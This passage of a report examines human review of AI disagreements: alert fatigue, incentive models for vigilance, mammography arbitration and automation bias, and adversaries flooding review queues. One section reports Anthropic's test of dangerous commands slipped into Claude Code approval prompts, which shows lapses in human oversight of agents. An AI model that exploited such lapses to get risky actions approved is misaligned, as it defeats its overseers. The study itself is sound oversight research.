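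The best field evidence comes from hospital and clinic software that shows clinicians a warning or reminder when a patient's record meets a fixed rule. Earlier studies found clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

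Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. A clinician's number of patients or visits made no difference, so the problem was the number of reminders per visit rather than the amount of work.

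Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders to see whether clinicians responded less as the novelty wore off, and found no decline. But in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Ancker and colleagues measured how readily clinicians respond to alerts, not how accurately they judge them. With more than a million alerts, the researchers couldn't check which ones deserved a response, and a doctor who overrides the same reminder for the third time may be right. Their finding about repeated reminders is still useful when disagreement between models triggers a review, because two models that disagree about a customer's rent payment in March will probably disagree about it again in April. A bank could reuse the first verdict for identical payments instead of asking its analysts every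 month.

Hospital wards have a similar problem with monitors that patients wear. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that 30 of 48 studies of their alerts found mainly negative effects, and that nurses sometimes ignored the alarms or switched them off.

### Hurried decisions

A backlog gives reviewers a reason to stop looking sooner, though the evidence for this effect is less direct than for the other three. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport. The screeners showed little sign of declining vigilance when images arrived at a low or medium rate, but their vigilance did decline at a high rate.

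Working faster may do little harm until reviewers run short of time. The English mammogram readers sped up by a quarter over a long session without missing more cancers, but nobody was hurrying them. Norwegian radiologists spent less time on each case to begin with, and researchers there used a model to estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in detected cancers.

Hurrying is tempting because slightly faster reviews can greatly shorten waits in a busy queue. If the single reviewer who is busy 95% of the time cuts each three-minute review by 18 seconds, utilisation falls to 85.5% and the average time to a verdict falls from an hour to 19 minutes. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see the improvement but not any extra mistakes.

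### People supervising AI agents

Some of the most detailed recent figures on human review come from software developers who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It asked about every action the user hadn't already allowed, regardless of model disagreement or risk score, so nearly all the prompts were for harmless actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

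Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no when the questions were larger and less frequent.

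Anthropic tested reviewers' attention by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

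An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 that it missed, about 5%, and 137 of the 937 that it caught, about 15%. In this test, people were therefore less useful on the commands that the classifier missed, though six refusals are too few for a precise estimate.

The study has clear limits. Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval with its classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. The study also can't separate the effects of a long watch, rare targets and a history of needless prompts, because testers experienced all three at once.

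### Why more reliable AI makes vigilance costlier

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that careless supervision can be a rational response to good AI. Checking a system that is almost always right takes effort and almost never changes the outcome, so an employer must pay more to make checking worthwhile. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says organisations may respond by delaying advanced AI, relying on it without supervision and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

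Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share p of tasks, and a worker who makes effort e catches such an error with probability q(e). The final answer is then right with probability

1 − p + p q(e).

If the employer pays R for each right answer, effort affects the worker's income only through the last term. A worker who cares about nothing but pay and effort will work harder until the extra income equals the extra cost of effort, c′(e):

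R p q′(e) = c′(e).

For a given effort, R must therefore double whenever p halves. In a simple version with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, an employer who wants reviewers to catch half of the AI's errors must pay 5 units per right answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 units if it is wrong 1% of the time. Spot checks don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero, though more elaborate schemes might slow the growth.

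In a disagreement queue, the easy option is to clear every alert. A reviewer who does this is wrong only on the share of alerts that are real problems (the yield), so a queue with a yield of 0.25% would require ten times as much pay per right verdict as one with a yield of 2.5% to make careful review worthwhile. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look. A disagreement trigger can also show reviewers where to look, but only if a reasonable share of its alerts are worth checking.

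Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If a share ρ of tasks are planted and the bonus is b, a worker who values money at face value chooses effort so that

ρ b q′(e) = c′(e).

The result no longer depends on the AI's natural error rate p. In the simple version, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 10 units for each one caught would again lead the worker to catch half of them. The bonuses would cost an average of 0.25 units per task, however reliable the AI became.

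The result holds only if workers respond only to pay and can't recognise the planted tasks. Mammogram readers don't fit that description well. They find fewer than one cancer per hundred women, yet they found as large a share of the cancers after 200 cases as at the start. Professional standards, regular audits and concern for patients may keep them attentive without a bonus for each cancer they find.

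Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people put in less effort when their AI is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Those with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

### FALCON: adjusting the queue to a tiring reviewer

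If reviewers' accuracy changes during a shift, a system could account for that when deciding which cases to send them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called FALCON. It uses learning to defer rather than a disagreement trigger, and its reviewers are simulated.

The simulated reviewer first warms up and then tires. If ρ is now the number of cases the person has judged so far and L is the length of the session, accuracy rises from w₀ to a peak according to

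w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) (ρ / ρ̂L)²,

where ρ̂ is the fraction of L at which the peak comes. After that it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum, w_base:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ̄L)]).

Here k sets how steep the fall is, and ρ̄L is its midpoint. With one of the paper's sets of values, a reviewer in a 100-case session starts at 90% accuracy, rises to nearly 100% around the fifth case, falls to 85% around the 38th and ends at about 70%.

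FALCON assigns each image to the AI or the reviewer based on the image and the reviewer's workload, measured as the number of cases sent to the reviewer so far. Each referral therefore makes the reviewer slightly better or worse at later cases. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible over the whole session. If it refers more or fewer cases than a set range allows, training adds a penalty that grows until referrals stay within the range. FALCON can therefore send a hard case to the reviewer early in a session but give an equally hard one to the AI once the reviewer is tired.

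The main score is average accuracy as the AI's share of the cases goes from none to all. On four sets of images, FALCON beat the best of four other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The next table shows results on one of those sets, after every method had trained on the fatigue pattern in question:

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.6% | 78.8% |
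| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

Tracking workload helps most when workload has the largest effect on reviewers' accuracy. The results can't show whether real reviewers tire in this way. For a comparison with human data, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. They applied it to simulated judgements of colon tissue images. The far larger English study found no such fall over 200 mammograms. A screening service that used FALCON's curve would take cases away from readers just as they were making fewer false recalls.

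The simulation also assumes that a reviewer at a given workload is equally likely to err on every image, and that every case is equally tiring. A service would do better to measure its own reviewers' accuracy over a shift before adopting any fatigue curve.

### Distressing material and staff turnover

Content moderators may have to look at violence or abuse all day, which can harm them and lead some to quit. The rule for choosing which posts they review affects how much of it they see. On the invented platform, moderators who review only disputed posts see 100 harmful posts a day. They would see 950 if they also reviewed the posts that both models flag, to correct wrongful removals.

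Turnover then adds to the pressure on those who stay. The platform's team has only two spare hours a day. If one moderator leaves, the team loses six hours a day, and the queue grows until the platform hires and trains a replacement. A platform that compares triggers only by review time would miss both effects.

### Remedies

Laboratory studies mostly find that breaks reduce the decline in vigilance, whether or not people choose when to take them. European rules require airport baggage screeners to take a break after every 20 to 30 minutes of viewing. But in an airport study, screeners who worked 20-minute sessions found the same share of simulated threats as those who could choose when to stop, up to 60 minutes. Breaks may also have a drawback. English mammogram readers who had been away for at least eight hours began by recalling about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when shorter breaks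 were included, and the rate then fell as they worked. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of up to 200 cases, with readers deciding when to stop.

An observational study cited in the report of the English trial found that readers who judged mammograms in batches recalled fewer women than those who judged them one at a time, and detected as many cancers. Breast screening arbitration could wait to collect a batch, unlike a service with urgent cases.

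The airport comparison gives little support for a strict limit on viewing time, but there is better evidence for limiting the number of poor alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after their hospital removed irrelevant ones, and they suggest starting with repeated alerts for the same patient.

**Seeded test cases.** If reviewers miss targets because targets are rare, an organisation can add test cases that it knows contain targets. Airports do this with software that inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. Of the 250 real displays, 10% contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays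 that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those 50, the students found more of the targets in the real displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often among the planted test cases. Becker and colleagues conclude that test cases help by making a target seem more common, and that they work only if they closely resemble real cases. Planting old frauds in analysts' queues may therefore do little to help them notice a new kind.

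*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve detection of rare targets, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

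Seeding also takes up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues used one test case for every five real ones. At that ratio, the invented platform would add 808 test cases to its 4,040 alerts, which would require 40 more hours of work a day, or seven more reviewers.

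## How reviewers settle a disagreement

A reviewer who opens an alert sees two conflicting opinions about one case. The display may label each opinion as human or AI, or omit its source. It may also include a score, reasons for each opinion and the person's earlier records. The reviewer can side with either opinion, and may notice something that neither judge considered.

Review adds nothing if the reviewer always sides with the same judge. On the invented platform, a reviewer who always followed the first model would leave 3,070 errors a day, as many as with that model alone, even though the platform would also run a second model and pay for 202 hours of review. Similarly, in a screening service that pairs a person with an AI model, an arbitrator who always sides with the same reader reduces the process to reading by the AI alone or by one person.

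Small error rates also matter when few alerts are harmful. If the platform's reviewers blocked 80 of the 100 harmful cases among the alerts and 3% of the 3,940 harmless ones, they would block more harmless cases (118) than harmful ones.

### Disputes between a reader and an AI model

Warren and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people settle these disagreements. Their sample of 50,000 women from two London centres shrank to 45,602, mainly because the AI couldn't process some mammograms, such as those of women with implants. They paired the first reader with the AI (the AI arm) and compared this with the original pair of human readers (the human arm). Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the human arm and 5,283 from the AI arm.

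The pairs looked at the current mammograms, and any from the previous screening round, before they saw the earlier opinions. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. The boxes had no score or explanation, and the pairs always knew which opinion was the AI's.

Replacing the second reader halved the number of first and second readings at both centres, but the effect on arbitration depended on the centre's rule:

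| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements only | Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 (up 142%) | 3,125 (up 22%) |
| Women recalled, human arm | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Women recalled, AI arm | 3.7% | 4.2% |

Human readers flagged women more readily at the centre that arbitrates every recall, while the AI performed much the same at both centres, so replacing a human reader with the AI added fewer new flags there. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, and total reading time still fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

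The study followed the women for 39 months, so it could also count cancers that nobody found at the original screening. Some caused symptoms before the next appointment (interval cancers), and others were found at the next screening three years later. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two judges recommended recalling the woman, and "after" means that the arbitrated process recalled her.

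| | Number of women | Human arm: before | Human arm: after | AI arm: before | AI arm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity (women without cancer) | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

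Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the cancers that surfaced later, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, which cut the AI arm's lead from 73 cancers to 10. Across all cancers, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, which met the study's requirement that AI be no more than five percentage points worse. The AI did not lead to earlier detection, although its flags before arbitration had made that look possible.

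### The 93 overruled cancers

In 93 cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer and the pair of readers decided not to recall her. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 came to light at the next screening. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, which allowed a comparison with the AI's boxes:

| What the AI had marked | Cases |
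|---|---|
| Only the wrong place | 36 |
| The cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |

In the 36 cases where the AI marked the wrong place, it was right to flag the woman but gave the readers no good reason to recall her. A pair of readers who saw healthy tissue inside the box judged that area correctly. Misplaced boxes also inflate the AI's apparent skill at early detection. On its own, it flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of cancers found at the next screening, but these figures fall to 16% and 15% if a flag counts only when a box is in the right place.

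The readers could also compare against earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't use. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers may have dismissed some flags because nothing seemed to have changed. Wrongly placed boxes may also have distracted them. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 such boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

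The readers' willingness to overrule the AI also produced the gain in specificity. The AI flagged 3,124 women without cancer whose cases went to arbitration, and the readers correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. If they had accepted the AI's opinion for these women and the 93 with cancer, they would have recalled 2,400 more women and found at most 93 more cancers, or about one for every 26 women. Among the women the AI arm did recall, one in five had cancer. The yield from the extra recalls would probably have been even lower than one in 26, because further tests might not have found a cancer that surfaced three years later.

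Overruling the AI was therefore often a reasonable decision that later proved wrong. Some of these wrong decisions also reflect ordinary variation between panels. In the human arm, which used no AI, the pairs dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the screening service had caught. The clearest evidence that arbitration rejected good AI advice is the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer.

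Readers might use the AI differently with more experience. Only one of the 22 had worked with AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Study conditions may also have made them more or less cautious than usual.

### Distrust of AI opinions

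Readers might overrule an AI because its opinion is weak or because it comes from an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by varying the source of the first opinion at random. Four radiologists acted as second readers, and each read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see boxes drawn by the first reader, which was either a commercial AI model or one of five other radiologists. For half the cases, they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist. The second reader saw every case, whether or not there was a disagreement, and had the final say.

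Final decisions were correct in 85.0% of cases when a person read first and 80.8% when the AI did. The AI was the weaker first reader because, although it found about as many cancers as the radiologists, its specificity was 71.5% and theirs averaged 84.5%. But after adjusting for whether the first opinion was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. The second readers were more willing to correct an AI's mistake than a colleague's. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source of the first opinion and 13.6% when they didn't.

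The second readers were sometimes wrong to be this sceptical. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. Knowing about the AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because they didn't know about it in six of the 13 cases. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

Second readers were best at correcting the AI's errors when the finding had a familiar, harmless explanation. They rejected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. These rates may not hold in ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer and readers usually have earlier mammograms to compare. After reweighting the results to a realistic cancer rate, Sossavi and colleagues estimated that the two arrangements would recall 17% and 21% of women, four to five times the rate in London.

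Evidence from live screening also shows that panels treat AI flags differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added an AI model to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. A consensus panel discussed every woman any of the three had flagged and could see the AI's results.

| Who flagged the woman | Cases discussed | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls |
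|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human reader | 1,403 | 689 (49%) | 105 | 15.2 |
| Only the AI | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7 |

The panels were much less likely to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged. The few they did recall were less than half as likely to have cancer as the recalled women whom people had flagged. This suggests that the panels had good grounds for caution, because if they had been too strict with the AI's flags, those few should have been unusually likely to have cancer. The comparison is rough, because the cases flagged by people include obvious cancers that would raise the average. It also can't show what the panels missed, because most of the women they didn't recall had no further tests.

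### An arbitrator who never sees the AI

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated a disagreement trigger using stored labels, so the AI could not influence the reviewer. Three specialists in Seoul had independently labelled 6,904 photographs of the retina for three eye diseases. In the simulation, an AI and one specialist each gave an opinion, and if they differed, a second specialist's existing label settled the case. The result is the same as a majority vote among the AI and the two specialists.

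This arrangement needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per image, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read every image and the third settled disputes. For diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins, on which the specialists nearly always agreed, accuracy didn't differ significantly. For age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, it depended on which specialists worked with the AI:

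| Who decided | Share of images each specialist called diseased | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 17.4%, 7.8% and 12.5% | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| AI with specialists 1 and 3 | 17.4% and 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| AI with specialists 1 and 2 | 17.4% and 7.8% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| AI with specialists 2 and 3 | 7.8% and 12.5% | 84.2% | 99.7% |

The first specialist found this disease in more than twice as many images as the second. When the AI worked with the two more cautious specialists, they outvoted it on many images where it was right, and its advantage disappeared. An organisation can therefore change its review results by changing the reviewers, even if the models and the trigger for review stay the same.

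The human labels corrected the AI's false alarms more reliably than its misses. For macular degeneration, they corrected 64% to 94% of the false alarms but only 3% to 30% of the misses, because both specialists had to see the disease to outvote the AI.

Because the specialists never saw the AI's opinion, the study can't show how they would have responded to it. Their labels also helped create the reference diagnosis, which favours the all-human process. Baek and colleagues excluded 131 images that were too borderline to classify for macular degeneration, and two of the four authors worked for the AI's developer.

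### Over-reliance on AI

The opposite failure, automation bias, is a tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

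Real AI output can have a similar effect. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten NHS readers, who judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial model. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze less often on those images. When the AI had marked a harmless area, specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Almost half the cases contained an AI error, far more than in practice. Every reader also used the AI in the second round, so familiarity with the images may have affected the results.

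In a disagreement-triggered system, it is more dangerous for a reader to trust the AI when it marks nothing than to trust its marks. Believing a false mark leads at worst to an unnecessary recall. But if the AI misses a cancer and the reader passes the mammogram because nothing was marked, the two agree and no alert is triggered. If the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had been first readers paired with that AI, the share of the AI's missed cancers that triggered an alert would have fallen from 71% to 39%.

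Reviewers in the same service can rely on the AI too much at one stage and distrust it at another. A first reader who sees the AI's output too early may miss the same things it missed, and an arbitrator who has seen many of its false flags may dismiss a correct one.

### Designing the review screen

**Hiding the other opinion.** Human reviewers also influence one another. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in England, where the second reader could see the first reader's decision in about two thirds of cases. When the first reader wanted a recall, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader didn't want a recall, seeing the decision made no difference.

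Each disagreement avoided this way may mean one fewer case goes to arbitration. When the first reader's opinion was hidden, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when it was visible, and cancer detection didn't differ significantly. Part of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves, because first readers at centres that hid opinions also recalled fewer women, even though they had no earlier opinion to see.

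How much a first opinion influences the second reader depends on who gave it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screening examinations and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. A service that counts disagreements could mistake this deference for accuracy.

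These results favour hiding the AI's output from first and second readers until they have recorded a decision. An arbitrator's position differs because the disagreement already exists and the AI's marks show where to look. None of these studies compared arbitrators who saw both opinions with arbitrators who saw neither.

**Asking for an independent judgement first.** *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in live care in a German screening programme that lets the radiologist decide first. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI rates the mammogram as highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the area. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers. The radiologists clearly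 considered the alerts without always following them. About 9% of alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, far above the 0.8% yield in GEMINI, but the two figures aren't comparable because the German alerts appeared to one reader and the other might have found the same cancer.

Reviewing disagreements in the other direction found much less cancer. The software also labelled the least suspicious mammograms as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus meeting anyway, and only 20 of the women (0.25%) had cancer.

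Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still change a correct answer to a wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and switched to the wrong answer in 33.9% when they decided first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends reading the image before opening the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. His experiment suggests that the protection is weak, though only six radiologists took part.

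Recording the first judgement is still useful because it preserves the disagreement and lets the organisation check whether people change their minds for better or worse. The record should include the chosen action as well as the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had classified an image correctly still followed the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases when deciding how to manage the patient.

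**Showing the model's reasons.** In Pesapane's experiment, adding a heatmap (a coloured overlay of the areas that influenced the AI) roughly halved both error rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain part of the gain. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that accuracy fell when people saw a heatmap and rose again when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

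Heatmaps and the boxes in the London study show where the AI found something but not why it matters. Warren and colleagues suggest labelling each box with the type of abnormality and a confidence value, and reducing the number of false boxes. Fewer boxes would also save time. Readers in Taib's study took a median of 25 seconds when the AI had marked nothing and 34 seconds when it had marked four or more areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

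### Fraud and content moderation

The evidence on over-reliance comes from readers who saw one AI opinion, while a reviewer in a fraud or moderation queue may see two conflicting ones. This could make blind trust less likely, since there is no single recommendation to follow, but a reviewer could still come to favour one of the models. An organisation can detect this by counting how often each reviewer sides with each model.

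A fraud reviewer can also get new evidence by calling the customer, whereas an arbitrator at a screening centre mostly studies the same images again. The call works well when a criminal has taken over an account, because the real customer will deny ordering the payment. It works less well when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will confirm the payment.

Reviewers' decisions are harder to judge in banking than in screening. Warren and colleagues could identify 93 wrongly overruled flags only because they had 39 months of follow-up. If a bank releases a fraudulent payment, the victim will probably complain, but if it refuses a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was honest.

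Moderation has no equivalent of a biopsy to show which reviewer is right. The closest parallel among these studies is macular degeneration, where the result depended on who settled the dispute. Suppose 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a post. Two moderators chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single review would decide the case almost by chance. Hiding opinions or improving explanations wouldn't change that if the moderators disagree about the rule itself. For such posts, the platform would need a clearer rule or a panel large enough that its verdict doesn't depend on who is on duty.

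## How adversaries exploit the trigger and the queue

A fraudster or spammer chooses what to send and when, and can try again after a refusal. The report has so far assumed that cases reach the models more or less by chance.

### Repeated attempts

On the invented platform, 5% of harmful cases get past both models. If attempts were independent, a sender who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. In practice they aren't independent, because models tend to repeat a shared mistake on similar cases. A sender who finds such a mistake can keep using it, and reviewers won't see the cases because they raise no alert.

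Each response also gives the sender information. A single model accepts or refuses a case, but a disagreement trigger adds a third outcome, a delay, which may show that the models disagreed on the case.

In the best-documented probing of payment systems, criminals attempt small or zero-value transactions on stolen card numbers to learn which cards still work, as Mastercard's *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks* explains. In enumeration attacks, software guesses card details by trying many combinations. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) records a 13% rise over six months in the number of distinct enumeration attacks Visa blocked. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found card-checking services on the dark web abusing more than 1,350 legitimate merchant accounts. It hadn't seen 94% of those accounts before 2025, which suggests that criminals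 switch accounts to avoid detection.

These are companies' own counts of real attacks, but the attackers were testing whether a card works, not looking for a fraud model's threshold. Disagreement triggers in banking are still mostly proposals, so we lack field evidence of attackers probing them.

### What a flood costs

Suppose the platform hires enough reviewers to keep utilisation at 80%. To handle 202 hours of alerts a day, it needs about 252 hours of reviewers' time, or 42 people. If someone sends 1,000 extra cases on which the models disagree, the additional 50 hours of work will fill almost all of the team's remaining capacity. With 2,000 extra cases, about 1,000 of the 6,040 alerts would go unreviewed each day. If reviewers picked alerts at random, they would miss about 17 of the 100 harmful cases among the platform's usual alerts.

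The attacker pays for each attempt and the platform for each review. If an attempt costs a, a review costs r, and a share d of attempts raise an alert, then for every dollar the attacker spends, the platform spends

r d / a.

Suppose a review costs $1 in wages, each attempt costs the attacker one cent, and half of the attempts raise an alert. The platform then spends $50 on reviews for every dollar the attacker spends, even if its reviewers correctly reject every case.

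A sender who knows where the models disagree can flood the review queue with far fewer cases. The models disagree on only about 4% of ordinary harmless cases, so a sender choosing such cases blindly would have to submit about 25,000 to raise 1,000 alerts, increasing the day's traffic by a quarter. If the sender can choose cases that split the models half the time, 2,000 are enough.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows mathematically that if review work grows by a fixed percentage while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work must eventually exceed the capacity. Applied to the platform's 202 hours of work and 252 hours of capacity, with six hours a day per reviewer, this gives:

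| Monthly growth in review work | Reviewers hired each month | Work first exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Month 9 |
| 5% | 2 | Month 17 |
| 2.5% | 1 | Month 32 |

Halving the growth in work gives far more time than doubling the rate of hiring. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes imposing a cost on each submission beyond ordinary limits. The cost would be tied to the sender's identity, and senders couldn't pay it in bulk. The proposal is based only on the model.

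An attacker may also use a flood of alerts to hide a real attack. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) modelled this for control rooms in industrial plants, where decoys trigger alerts that keep operators from noticing the real one. In simulations, making selected categories of alert less noticeable reduced the risk by up to 20%. The most destructive floods also required too many resources to be worthwhile for the attacker, but that protection weakens as decoys require fewer resources.

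Much of the harm from overload may come from cases that nobody opens. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents allocated resources. An auditor limited to one review per turn covered 65.6% of cases instead of 100%, but its accuracy on the cases it reviewed barely changed. Human reviewers might become less accurate if they hurry.

### Floods of reports

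The clearest real example of overload comes from software security. Many projects pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting vulnerabilities. People check the reports as they arrive, so there is no disagreement trigger.

Each security report sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, according to curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. Only about 5% of reports in the first half of 2025 were genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years, so the team spent at least 30 hours for each real vulnerability. About a fifth of the reports were obviously AI-generated, and many of the others were just as poor. Most of the senders may not have been adversaries, since Stenberg thinks many believed they were helping.

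The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports fell substantially. It moved to another reporting platform at the same time, which may explain part of the fall. According to Stenberg's *The pressure*, reports returned from about March at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. But these reports were detailed and of much higher quality, so defences against worthless submissions couldn't relieve the queue, and the team soon had a record number of confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

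Other organisations have closed their queues. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme from 1 October 2026, Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google attributed the pause to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It directs researchers to its other programmes, but a pause turns away honest reports as well as bad ones.

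The surge has been uneven. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to curl rose sharply over a year, while reports to comparable open-source programmes, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly.

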